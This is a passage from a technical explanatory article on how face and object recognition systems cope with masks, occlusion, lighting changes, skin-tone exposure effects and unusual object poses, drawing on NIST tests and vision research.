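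Accuracy on unmasked faces was a poor predictor of accuracy on masked ones. The VisionLabs and Dahua algorithms were almost equally accurate without masks, but when the mask covered the nose, the Dahua algorithm made three times as many errors as the other.

### Which step fails, and why colour matters

Some algorithms failed before they computed an embedding, or template. On a sample of 10,000 pictures with the mask over the nose, S1's algorithm produced no template for 93%, and its false non-match rate (FNMR) on the full set was 95%. Idemia's algorithm failed to produce a template for under 1% of the sample but had an FNMR of 65%, so nearly all its errors came from low similarity scores. Bad alignment may have caused some of those low scores, because an algorithm can produce a template from a wrongly located region or from something that is not a face.

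Wide masks gave roughly twice the false non-match rate of rounder ones that left more of the cheeks exposed, as expected if hiding more of the face causes more errors. Most algorithms also made more errors with black masks than with light-blue ones. Hidden area does not explain this effect, since masks of the same shape cover the same amount of the face whatever their colour.

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, added red and white masks and found that red was often harmful too. In the most striking case, an algorithm from Cyberlink had a false non-match rate, with the mask over the nose, of 13.2% for white, 13.7% for light blue, 16.1% for black and 42.9% for red. The visible part of the face was the same every time, so the extra errors must come from how the software handled the mask. They could arise in detection, alignment or the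 embedding, but NIST did not look for the cause.

If the software rejects a traveller, they can usually try again with a better pose or expression. Ngan and colleagues point out that a second attempt may not help if the algorithm fails systematically on masks. They included the lowest mask position partly because an officer could ask people to pull the mask below the nose briefly.

### What adaptation recovered

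The November 2020 report added 65 newer algorithms, for a total of 152. The table compares older and newer algorithms from five developers, chosen to show the range of outcomes. All the masked results are for light-blue masks over the nose.

| Developer | Older, no mask | Older, masked | Newer, no mask | Newer, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.1% | 64.7% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| iQIYI | 1.3% | 28.7% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
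| Dahua | 0.4% | 17.8% | 0.3% | 6.6% |
| Intel Research Group | 2.2% | 61.8% | 1.1% | 16.0% |
| Awidit Systems | 12.3% | 86.4% | 22.8% | 86.7% |

Idemia cut its error rate on masked faces by a factor of 12 in nine months. Its algorithm also improved on uncovered faces, but that explains only a small part of the gain. The older version made 58 times as many errors with masks as without, and the newer one made 11 times as many. This strongly suggests that Idemia worked on masks specifically, although Ngan and colleagues had no information about which algorithms were designed for masked faces.

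Most developers gained less. The median masked FNMR of the newer algorithms was about 25% lower than that of the older ones, and some newer algorithms that did well on uncovered faces still rejected 10 to 40% of masked ones. The best result did not improve. Deepglint had submitted its algorithm in November 2019, before the pandemic, and a year later it still had the lowest FNMR of all 152 algorithms for every type of mask on which NIST reported its results. Tolerance of masks was therefore already possible with 2019 technology, and more developers achieved some of it in 2020.

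Even the best error rates on masked faces, between 2.4% and 5%, were only about as good as the best rates on uncovered faces three years earlier, in mid-2017.

### False matches between masked faces

When only the new picture showed a mask, the false match rate (FMR) usually fell slightly, by less than half. The mask made the new picture less similar to every portrait, including those of strangers. Pictures that produced no template also lowered the FMR, because NIST counted them as low scores.

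The second study also drew masks on the stored portraits, to imitate an airport that photographs a masked passenger at check-in and compares her with that picture at the gate. Many algorithms then rejected fewer genuine pairs, but at the same threshold most had a false match rate 10 to 100 times higher. A nominal rate of one in 100,000 rose to between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* notes that a stranger is therefore far more likely to unlock a phone if its stored picture shows the owner masked.

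Algorithms from Idemia and Pensees kept a nearly constant false match rate regardless of which pictures had masks, so the rise is avoidable. Ngan and colleagues outline one way to avoid it. The software first checks each picture for a mask. It computes a template of the region around the eyes for every face, and also a whole-face template if the face is uncovered. It then compares the whole-face templates when neither picture has a mask, and the eye templates otherwise.

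### Real masks, sunglasses and hands

Drawn masks fit the face better than many real ones, and NIST's had no patterns, logos or folds. NIST added them after the photographs were taken, so they could not affect the camera's exposure or focus. A real black mask reflects little light, which may lead an automatic camera to brighten the picture until the skin around the eyes is overexposed. A white mask may cause that skin to be underexposed, and some cameras may fail to focus on a masked face.

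The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested face recognition on people wearing real masks in autumn 2020. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*, 582 volunteers walked up to the cameras one at a time in airport-like conditions. The test combined six cameras with 13 matching algorithms. The median combination identified about 77% of masked volunteers, and the best identified 96%. Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* reported in 2021 that a third of the systems matched at least 95% of unmasked volunteers in every racial group, but even the best systems fell below 95% for Black volunteers wearing masks.

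The DHS rates include failures to take a usable picture, which a better embedding network cannot fix. NIST's design leaves them out because every picture already existed. In the next DHS test, in 2021, which also concentrated on masks, three quarters of all errors occurred while taking the photograph and a quarter in matching, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*.

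All these results are for systems from 2021 or earlier, most of which developers have since replaced. NIST's mask test was still running in December 2023, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*. The 2020 rates help explain how masks cause errors, but they are not estimates for a product on sale in 2026. A buyer would need results for the particular algorithm, preferably from tests with real masks in front of the buyer's own cameras.

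Unlike masks, sunglasses hide the eye region, which recognition of masked faces depends on and which contains two of the landmarks that alignment uses most. The NIST mask studies did not measure the effect of sunglasses. Grother searched successfully with a snapshot of himself in sunglasses, but one search is not enough to establish an error rate. Hands are skin-coloured and have no fixed shape or position, so learning to detect masks is little help to a program when a person rests her chin on her fist.

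### People and networks looking at fragments

Occlusion is harder to handle for objects than for faces, because almost anything can stand in front of an object. A parked car may be behind a tree, a cyclist or another car, and developers cannot prepare a classifier for each of these as they did for masks.

In *Recurrent Computations for Visual Pattern Completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018) showed people objects from categories such as faces, chairs and vehicles through small openings. People recognised many objects with less than 15% of the object visible. They did much worse when a noise pattern immediately followed the picture, which interrupts the brain's processing. Brain responses recorded by electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients also came later for partly visible objects than for whole ones. Both results suggest that the brain needs extra time to make sense of fragments.

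Most convolutional classifiers are feed-forward, so each layer passes its results on once and never revises them. The feed-forward networks in the study were poor at recognising objects from fragments. Tang and colleagues then added recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the same layer several times. They set these connections so that the layer stored its responses to whole objects, and its response to a fragment moved towards the nearest stored one. The connections restored much of the lost accuracy, and many of the same pictures were difficult for both the network and people.

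For example, suppose a layer with four units has stored (1, 1, −1, −1) for a chair and (1, −1, 1, −1) for a car. A fragment of a chair activates only the first two units and gives (1, 1, 0, 0). At each step, the layer multiplies every stored pattern by its overlap with the current state, adds the results and keeps only the signs. The overlap is 1 + 1 = 2 for the chair and 1 − 1 = 0 for the car, so the state becomes (1, 1, −1, −1), the complete chair. If the fragment had activated only the first unit, both overlaps would be 1 and would not distinguish the chair from the car.

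Recurrence can thus strengthen a weak response or complete a partial one, but it uses stored patterns to fill in what is missing. This helps with categories whose members share parts. It helps less with a stranger's face, because the network has no stored pattern for that person's chin. The experiment shows that recurrence is sufficient to explain the human results, but other explanations are possible. For example, a deeper feed-forward network can carry out several steps of the same calculation in successive layers.

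The fragments in that study had no competing objects in front of them. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, covered most of each target object with other real objects, in real scenes. People remained accurate, but the convolutional networks did not. Even networks modified to handle uniform patches failed, so tolerance of such patches is a poor guide to tolerance of occlusion by real objects.

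### Letting the visible parts vote

In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that can label part of an object as covered. They kept the convolutional layers, which produce a list of numbers f_p for each position p in the picture, and replaced the final layers with a model of how parts make up an object.

The model contains a dictionary of part-like patterns, such as a piece of a wheel or the corner of a window. For each category y, it stores how likely each pattern is at each position, which gives a probability p(f_p | y) for what the network finds there. (A category has several such maps, because a bus looks different from the front and from the side.) A separate occluder model gives the probability p(f_p | occluder) of finding the same numbers on something that is not one of the target objects. The score for a category is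 the product over all positions of

max[ (1 − π) p(f_p | y), π p(f_p | occluder) ],

where π is the assumed chance that a position is covered. At each position, the model uses whichever explanation fits better.

In this invented example, a tree covers the front of a bus, and the tree's texture happens to look much more like the front of a car than the front of a bus. The chance π is one half, so it affects both categories equally and can be left out.

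| Position | Bus | Car | Occluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Window | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Front (behind the tree) | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Product without the occluder model | 0.00056 | 0.002 | |
| Product with the occluder model | 0.056 | 0.004 | |

Without the occluder model, evidence from one covered position outweighs evidence from two visible ones, and the answer is "car". With it, the covered front counts equally for both categories, and "bus" is favored over "car" by 14 to one. The model also locates the occluder, although its training pictures have no occluder labels.

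Kortylewski and colleagues found that this classifier was much more accurate than ordinary convolutional networks on covered objects, both with occluders pasted in by software and in photographs of real scenes. It remained more accurate even when it had trained only on uncovered objects and the ordinary networks had trained on many covered ones. However, its positional maps describe each category rigidly, so they suit cars and buses, which have a fixed layout, better than cats, which curl up. The experiments also used few categories compared with ImageNet's 1,000.

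### A newer test with real occluders

The 2018 to 2020 studies used old network designs. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition Tasks?*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) compared these designs with later ones, including vision transformers. Many of their images came from videos in which real objects block one another, and they tested people on the same images.

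Newer convolutional networks did better than older ones, and transformers did better still, with accuracy only modestly below that of people. By 2024, the large gap between people and networks that Zhu and colleagues reported in 2019 had become much smaller. People still did far better than the networks at what Kassaw and colleagues call diffuse occlusion, where the object appears through many small openings, as behind a fence or leaves. Convolutional networks had the most trouble with it.

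Attention may be part of the reason. A transformer can give little weight to patches that show only a tree, whereas a convolutional filter near the tree's edge mixes tree and car into one number. A fence has edges everywhere, so filters mix fence and car at most positions. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because newer networks also differ from older ones in training methods and often in the amount of training data.

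### What training on covered pictures teaches

The easiest remedy is augmentation. Developers paste masks on faces or blank out random rectangles in the training images, keep the original labels and train as usual. The network might learn to infer what lies behind the cover, or just to ignore the cover and rely on what remains visible.

Inferring the hidden parts of a face adds no new evidence about whose face it is, because any guess about a covered nose has to come from the visible eyes and forehead. Inference can still help the software use the evidence in those visible regions, for example by putting masked and uncovered faces into comparable form, but it cannot distinguish two people who look alike around the eyes. Inference is more useful for objects, because a visible bonnet makes hidden wheels almost certain, whichever car it is.

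NIST's results are consistent with at least some products relying on the visible parts of the face. When the mask dropped from over the nose to below it, the FNMR of Deepglint's algorithm fell from 2.4% to 0.8%, so the software evidently made good use of the exposed nose. A newer algorithm from Fujitsu improved only from 4.3% to 3.3%, although its FNMR on uncovered faces was 0.8%. Judging only from these error rates, it seems to switch to the eye region when a face has any mask, much as in the scheme that Ngan and colleagues describe.

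Studies of object recognition support the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues found that what a network learned from training with grey patches did not carry over to objects hidden by trees, which suggests that it had not learned to reason about hidden parts. Kortylewski and colleagues found that ordinary networks trained with augmentation still performed much worse than a model that explicitly represents the occluder. Developers who train on partly covered images should therefore expect good results on the kinds of cover they include and should test any other kind separately.

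## Changes in lighting

Moving a lamp from one side of a room to the other leaves every facial feature in the same place in the image but changes the brightness of nearly every pixel. Alignment cannot correct this because it only moves pixels.

### How light makes an image

The standard model of a matte surface, such as paper or plaster, is called Lambertian. It gives the brightness of a point as

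I = ρ L cos θ,

where ρ is the reflectance (the share of light that the surface sends back), L is the strength of the light and θ is the angle between the direction the surface faces and the direction of the lamp. If θ is more than 90 degrees, the surface faces away from the lamp and its brightness is zero. Skin is roughly matte, apart from shiny patches on the nose and forehead.

The table applies the formula to three points on an invented face, with L = 1.

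| Point | Reflectance | Lamp 30° to the left | Lamp in front | Lamp 30° to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left cheek, facing 40° left | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Eyebrow, facing forward | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Right cheek, facing 40° right | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

Moving the lamp from left to right reverses which cheek is brighter. The eyebrow stays the darkest point because it differs from the skin in pigment as well as in the direction it faces.

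Suppose a program compared faces by the cosine similarity of these raw brightness values. The left-lit and right-lit pictures of this woman would score 0.65. If a second woman were identical except for lighter eyebrows, with a reflectance of 0.3, pictures of the two women both lit from the left would score 0.99. The program would therefore mistake the second woman for the first, but fail to recognise the first woman when the lamp moved to the other side.

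The amount of light matters much less than its direction. A lamp twice as strong doubles all three values, which leaves the cosine similarity unchanged. Software can also undo the doubling by dividing every pixel by the average pixel value.

The camera's exposure also multiplies every value, but a sensor can record only a limited range. If a value exceeds the maximum, the camera records plain white. If the values are very low, the differences between neighbouring points disappear in the sensor's noise. Software can brighten or darken the picture later, but it cannot restore the lost differences.

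### When light outweighs identity

Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition: The Problem of Compensating for Changes in Illumination Direction*, measured how much the direction of light affects pictures of real faces. They photographed 25 men without glasses or beards and changed one condition at a time. Before each photograph, they positioned the man's head so that his eyes and nose fell on fixed lines, which removed alignment errors. They counted a face as missed if its left-lit and right-lit pictures differed more than pictures of two different men under the same lamp.

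When the lighting changed, comparing raw pixels missed all 25 faces and confused each one with all the others. A smile caused no misses when the comparison used the whole face.

Engineers at the time hoped to solve the problem by filtering the picture before comparing it, for example by keeping only the edges. Adini and colleagues tried 107 such filters, and most missed more than half the faces. The best filter missed 20%. It responded to horizontal features such as the eyes and mouth, whose edges come largely from pigment. The test also favoured horizontal features because the lamp moved sideways, which mainly affected vertical ones. When the lamp moved only from the left to the centre, the best filters missed 8%.

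People did far better on the same collection of faces. After learning several of the men's faces, they recognized them in new light or from a new angle more than 97% of the time. When the pictures were upside down, they were right 89% of the time in new light. Adini and colleagues take this drop as a sign that people do not handle changes in lighting by filtering alone, since an edge filter should work equally well on an inverted face. They suggest that recognition systems need knowledge specific to faces.

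### Why no perfect filter exists

*In Search of Illumination Invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) proved that no filter of this kind can be perfect. A function that takes one picture and gives a result unaffected by lighting must give the same result for two pictures if a single object could have produced both under different lamps. If such an object exists for every pair of pictures, the function gives the same result for all pictures and cannot tell any two objects apart.

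The difficult part is showing that the object always exists. Suppose one picture shows Bea with the lamp directly to the right, and the other shows Anna with the lamp at the camera. If a point on the surface faces α degrees to the right, the formula gives a brightness of ρ sin α in the first picture and ρ cos α in the second. Dividing the first by the second removes the unknown reflectance ρ and leaves tan α, the slope of the surface. The reflectance can then be calculated from either picture. The table shows this calculation for three invented pixels.

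| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea's picture, lamp to the right | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Anna's picture, lamp at the camera | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Slope of the surface | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reflectance of the surface | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

At pixel 1, a slope of 0.5 means the surface faces 27 degrees to the right. A lamp on the right then gives 0.45 × sin 27°, or 0.2, and a lamp at the camera gives 0.45 × cos 27°, or 0.4. The same painted surface therefore looks like Bea under one lamp and Anna under the other.

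The full proof covers whole pictures and almost any two lamp directions. It assumes a matte object, one distant lamp per picture, and smooth pictures with no completely black points. Moses and Ullman had proved a similar result for objects made of separate patches floating in space. Chen and colleagues showed that it also holds for connected surfaces, and that the surface need not cast shadows on itself. They first ignored light that bounces from one part of the object to another, then showed that the result still holds for continuous functions when this light is included, because it becomes negligible if the surface is dark enough.

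The theorem depends on allowing objects of any shape and paint. The surface in the example slopes downward all the way across and its paint combines features of two women, so it looks like no human head. A system used only on heads can therefore treat such a surface as very improbable and conclude that the pictures show two people. It may occasionally be wrong, but the theorem only rules out being certain. Restricting the objects can also restore some exact invariants. Adini and colleagues cite proofs that a single picture of an object with matching left and right halves contains some information that lighting does not affect.

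The theorem also assumes that the system has no other pictures of the object in different light. A network often has only one photograph of a particular traveller, but it has learned from millions of training photographs how faces in general look as the light changes.

### A measure that usually works

Chen and colleagues then found that lighting seldom changes the direction of a picture's brightness gradient much. At each pixel, the gradient points in the direction in which the picture gets brighter fastest. At the edge of an eyebrow, it points from the hair to the skin whether the lamp is strong or weak, and for most lamp positions. On a curved surface of one colour, such as a mug, moving the lamp can reverse the gradient, but it still runs across the mug rather than along it.

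They checked this with 1,280 pictures of 20 objects, including a telephone and a folded cloth, taken under 64 flashes mounted on a dome. They then tested the method on 10 people, each photographed under 45 lamp positions. Given one front-lit picture of each person, it had to name the person in each of the other 440 pictures.

| Share of faces misidentified | Lamp up to 12° from the camera | 12° to 25° | 25° to 50° | 50° to 77° |
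|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of raw pixels | 0% | 0% | 11.7% | 65.0% |
| Gradient direction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Model of each face, including cast shadows | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Moderate changes in the direction of the light did not reduce accuracy even when raw pixels were compared, and a fairly simple method removed nearly all the errors at extreme angles. However, the test included only 10 people, which made it far easier than a police search. The method in the last row made no errors, but it needed several pictures of each person taken with the lamp near the camera.

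A small test shows a similar advantage for edge directions in dark pictures. *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection in Face Recognition Systems* (Pararajasingham, 2026) compared five older, hand-designed methods. The accuracy of one based on compressed pixel values fell from 76.5% on ordinary frontal pictures to 38% on dark ones, while that of a method that records edge directions rose from 81.5% to 86%. But a method that matches distinctive points fell from 78.5% to 26%, so discarding raw brightness does not guarantee success. The test used only 50 dark pictures and included no deep networks.

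### Nine pictures for almost any light

Lamps, windows and reflections can light an object in infinitely many ways. Basri and Jacobs (2003) showed in *Lambertian Reflectance and Linear Subspaces* that these arrangements nevertheless have simple effects on how a matte object looks.

Each small patch of the surface receives light from the whole hemisphere it faces, weighted by the cosine in the Lambertian formula. This averages out fine detail in the lighting. For example, replacing one large window with several small ones close together hardly changes the shading on a plaster head.

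Basri and Jacobs described the light arriving from all directions as a sum of standard patterns on a sphere, called spherical harmonics. The coarsest is constant. The next three each vary smoothly from one side of the sphere to the other, and the five after those are somewhat finer. The cosine weighting lets these nine patterns through and almost completely suppresses the rest. Together they account for about 99% of its effect, measured by the sum of squares. Every picture of the object from a fixed viewpoint is therefore close to

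c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + c₉b₉.

Here b₁ to b₉ are basis pictures that depend only on the object, and c₁ to c₉ are numbers that depend only on the light. The first basis picture gives the reflectance at each pixel. The next three multiply the reflectance by how far the surface faces right, up and towards the camera, and the last five use products of those quantities.

This separation can be used to recognize people. The system stores nine basis pictures for each person. Given a new photograph, it finds the nine numbers that bring each person's sum closest to the photograph and chooses the person with the smallest remaining difference. A photograph with 10,000 pixels gives 10,000 equations for nine unknowns, so the wrong person's basis pictures can rarely match it well.

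Ramamoorthi's *Analytic PCA Construction for Theoretical Analysis of Lighting Variability in Images of a Lambertian Object* explains why earlier experiments needed only about five dimensions. A single photograph shows only the surfaces that face the camera, and on those surfaces some of the nine basis pictures look much alike.

The nine-dimensional result assumes a convex object, one without hollows or projections, so that no part can cast a shadow on another. Faces do not meet this assumption because the nose projects. According to *Nine Points of Light*, pictures with cast shadows still lie near a low-dimensional space, though one with slightly more dimensions. Shine and overexposed areas also violate the result's assumptions, and a turned head needs a new set of basis pictures.

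The result is compatible with the theorem of Chen and colleagues, because the basis pictures come from a scan of the object or from several photographs of it. A border system with one passport portrait has neither and must rely on what it has learned from other faces. The result also suggests why lighting is easier to learn than yaw. A modest number of lights covers most of the variation in a face's shading, whereas turning the head keeps bringing new surfaces into view.

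### Deep networks under different lights

Before deep networks, the best commercial face recognition systems could perform as well as fingerprint readers when faces were frontal and evenly lit, but changes in pose and lighting were much harder to handle, as Gross, Baker and colleagues report in *Face Recognition Across Pose and Illumination*.

Deep networks largely solved the problem of changing light on controlled image sets. *Beyond Face Rotation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TP-GAN, reports tests on Multi-PIE, a collection of photographs taken with fixed cameras and flashes. The gallery held one front-lit frontal picture of each of 100 people, and the searches used pictures under 20 lighting conditions. Across all 20 conditions, Light CNN, an ordinary face network without frontalisation, had a rank-one accuracy of 99.8% for faces turned by 15 degrees and 9% for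 full profiles. The gallery was small and the flashes were bright enough for a good exposure, so the result is weak evidence about performance on dark streets. It does show that the direction of light alone had become a minor problem for a good network by 2017, unlike yaw.

Newer tests mostly use pictures in which several conditions vary together. NIST's verification tables have a separate category for large yaw, but none for lighting. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) presents 547,519 frames collected from online videos of 5,103 Brazilian politicians. The frames vary in lighting, compression, blur, pose and occlusion. A network trained with the ArcFace loss searched for each face among 70,861 official portraits and ranked the right person first 95.4% of the time. Ordinary variation in video lighting evidently does not prevent recognition in most frames.

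Rank-one accuracy was only 19.1% on the hardest 5% of the frames. This figure does not measure the effect of poor light, because Diano and colleagues defined the hard frames as those with a similarity of 0.30 or less to the person's portrait, and the low accuracy follows largely from that definition. The collection may also leave out the darkest faces, because it includes only faces that the detector found.

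Low light causes different problems from side light. The camera must either use a longer exposure, which blurs movement, or amplify a weak signal along with its noise. Brightening the finished picture also amplifies the noise. A phone can avoid much of this by supplying its own light. Apple's Face ID, for example, works in a dark room because it illuminates the face with infrared, which people can't see.

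*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tested object classifiers on ImageNet photographs that had been digitally altered at five strengths. ResNet50 mislabelled about 24% of the original photographs, roughly a third of those with raised brightness, and roughly 60% of those with lowered contrast. Lowering the contrast brings pixel values closer together, which weakens the edges between the object and its background. These alterations resemble overexposure and haze more than a moving lamp, and ResNet50 is now an old design. Training can correct much of this weakness, as it did for brightness and contrast in the 2021 experiments with computer-generated objects.

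### Faces lit from below

People also have trouble with some kinds of lighting. Johnston, Hill and Carman (1992), in *Recognising Faces*, found that people recognise familiar faces less accurately in photographs lit from below. They point out that turning a photograph of a top-lit face upside down makes the light appear to come from below. Tests that invert such photographs therefore change the apparent lighting as well as the orientation.

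Hill and Bruce (1995), in *Effects of Lighting on the Perception of Facial Surfaces*, studied face recognition without colour or skin texture. They scanned the heads of eight members of a psychology department with a laser and rendered them as plain matte surfaces, lit from 45 degrees above or below the line of sight. Twelve colleagues tried to name them. The colleagues recognised the men's faces better when the light came from above, in both frontal and three-quarter views. The direction of the light made no difference in profile, where the outline gives much of the information. It also made no significant difference for the women's faces, which the colleagues recognised poorly in all conditions (41% correct, compared with 75% for the men's).

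Light from above also helped people match unfamiliar faces across different views, and even unfamiliar shapes resembling amoebae, so having seen colleagues more often under ceiling lights may not fully explain the effect. Hill and Bruce argue that people assume light comes from above when they judge shape from shading. Networks may or may not judge shape this way, but their training photographs also mostly show scenes lit from above by the sun or ceiling lamps.

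### Exposure and skin tone

Dark skin reflects less light than pale skin, so it has lower pixel values in a photo taken with the same lighting and camera settings. Suppose a person's skin varies in brightness by 20% between the cheek and the side of the nose. If the exposure puts the skin at about 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the variation covers 40 levels. At 30, it covers only six, and noise can hide much of it. Cameras apply a curve that spreads out the dark values, which reduces this loss but doesn't remove it. Overexposure can also erase detail in pale skin.

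An automatic camera often sets the exposure for the whole scene. If a bright window is behind the traveller, the photograph may be too dark to use for a person with dark skin but still usable for a person with pale skin. Standards for document photographs require even light on the face, but many cameras at gates and kiosks rely on the light in the room.

In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2023) found a large difference in face brightness between African-American and Caucasian people, even with controlled photography. Pairs of different people had a higher false match rate when both faces were underexposed or both were overexposed. Similarity scores fell when the brightness of the two faces differed strongly. Poor exposure can thus cause both false matches and false non-matches, much as face masks do, because it removes detail and gives unrelated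 pictures something in common. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the light for each person.

In 2018, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested how much face recognition depends on the equipment that takes the picture. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) analysed this test, in which 363 volunteers used 11 commercial systems. One leading algorithm compared the resulting pictures, so differences between the systems came from how they captured faces, not from the matching software.

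Volunteers with darker skin generally took longer to get through the systems and had lower similarity scores against their own earlier photographs. Of the personal characteristics analysed, skin reflectance had the strongest overall effect, but its effect on the scores was larger on the less accurate systems and almost negligible on the most accurate one. Good image capture can therefore remove nearly all of the difference in these scores, at least with a good algorithm and in an indoor test. The 11 systems differed in more than their lighting, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from exposure.

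NIST's December 2019 report on demographic differences supports the same conclusion for false non-matches. In good mugshots, Black and white Americans had the lowest rates. In poorer pictures from border crossings, rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Because the disadvantage appears only in the poorer pictures, much of it probably comes from how they were taken.

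False matches followed a different pattern. Even with good photographs from applications for immigration benefits, many algorithms wrongly matched two people from the same West African, East African or East Asian country far more often than two people from the same Eastern European country. In some comparisons the rate was 100 times as high. Underexposure probably does not explain the high rates among East Asians. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters, although NIST did not establish the cause.

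The Brazilian videos show how easily a study can confuse these influences. Diano and colleagues found very high rank-one accuracy for every group in the easy and medium frames. In the hard frames, the network identified white politicians most often, followed by Black politicians and those who call themselves *parda*, a Brazilian census category with no exact English equivalent. Accuracy was lowest for politicians in the "yellow" and indigenous categories. The politicians chose their own categories, which don't measure skin tone, and some groups' videos may have been filmed better than others'. To separate the effects of skin tone and exposure, a study would have to measure both and film everyone with the same cameras and lamps.

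## Objects seen from unusual viewpoints

Objects appear in a wider range of positions than heads do. A bus may lie on its side after a crash, and a folding chair may hang on a wall with its legs towards the camera. Photographers seldom photograph objects in these positions, so a classifier has few examples to learn from.

Researchers mostly study these views with 3D computer models of objects. Software can turn a model to any angle and draw (or "render") it while keeping its shape, colours and lighting the same.

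### Random poses and targeted ones

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier from Google that labels about 77% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. From about 100 purchased 3D models, they kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that the network recognised well in ordinary views. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a fire engine, and ten were other things that might appear near a road, such as a traffic light and a German shepherd.

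Six numbers describe an object's pose relative to the camera: yaw, pitch, roll, horizontal position, vertical position and distance. Alcorn and colleagues first chose all six at random, allowing any angle of rotation but keeping the object's centre within the picture. They rendered three million poses of each object on a plain grey background, a million each in bright, medium and dark light, and recorded the network's top label for each image.

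For the median object, the top label was correct in 3.09% of the pictures, which is the basis of the paper's claim that networks misclassify 97% of poses. Accuracy was low in all three kinds of light but varied widely between objects. The network recognised the umbrella in 49.9% of its pictures, the street sign in 26.3%, the school bus in 3.5% and the jeep in 0.3%.

The 97% figure comes from randomly chosen angles, which produce upside-down buses as readily as upright ones, so it does not estimate how often a classifier fails in everyday use. Most of the correct answers came from pictures in which the object was close to the camera, so small size probably caused some of the failures, and the figure does not measure the effect of rotation alone. But a side experiment suggests that distance and position were not the main problem. When Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random search on three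 footballs, which look much the same from every side, the network misclassified only 4 to 5% of the pictures. It misclassified 47% of the pictures of a volleyball and 48% of those of a table tennis ball, but many of its wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball".

They then searched for poses that would produce a particular wrong label. The search began with the best of 300 random poses and adjusted it in 100 small steps. At each step, it estimated how the loss L for the wanted label responds to each number w that describes the pose:

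slope ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h,

where h is 0.001. The software rendered the object twice, with w slightly lower and slightly higher, and compared the two losses. It then moved every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, which makes the network more confident in the wrong label. For the median pairing of an object with a wrong label, this search succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with 78% for a purely random search. The wanted labels were the 50 wrong ones that each object had received most often, so other labels would probably be harder to produce.

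Rejecting low-confidence predictions would catch only some of the errors. The network's typical confidence was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right, but the median object still received 240 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7.

### How small a rotation is enough

To find out how far an object must move before the network fails, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 random poses of each object that the network classified correctly. They changed one of the six pose numbers at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The table gives medians over poses and objects.

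| What changed | New values that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the picture |
| Position across | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Position up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |

A turn of 8 to 10 degrees from a typical starting pose was therefore enough to cause an error. The true minimum may be smaller, since 100 random angles around a full circle leave gaps of several degrees.

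But the starting poses were random ones that the network happened to recognise, not ordinary views, and many may have been close to poses it did not recognise. The network tolerated yaw much better when objects were upright and seen from the side. In a separate check, Alcorn and colleagues turned each upright object through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees, at three distances, and the network labelled 83% of these views correctly. The small rotations in the table show that the recognisable poses occupy small, separate regions of the possible ones. They do not show that turning a bus 8 degrees from its position in an ordinary photograph would make the network fail.

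### Errors in other networks

Alcorn and colleagues also tested other networks on poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.9, using 1,350 poses of each object. The median error rate was 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet50, both trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The paper presents this as evidence that errors transfer between networks. However, AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of randomly chosen poses of these objects, so it would have failed on nearly all the poses whichever ones Inception-v3 had misclassified. The networks also seldom made the same mistake. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet50 did so in 27.7%.

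A test with YOLOv3 is more informative because it also included poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. YOLOv3 is a detector, which locates objects as well as naming them, and it was trained on a different collection of photographs, MS COCO. On the 13 objects that it was trained to recognise and handled well in ordinary views, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, but on only 19% of those that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. The two networks therefore failed on many of the same poses. Results again varied greatly between objects. Among the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, YOLOv3 recognised the jeans in 70% but the school bus in only 0.3%.

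Shared gaps in the training photographs are a plausible cause. For some of the difficult poses, Alcorn and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same category for the closest matches. They found none showing a mobile phone, school bus or garbage truck in a comparable pose.

### Rendered pictures and real photographs

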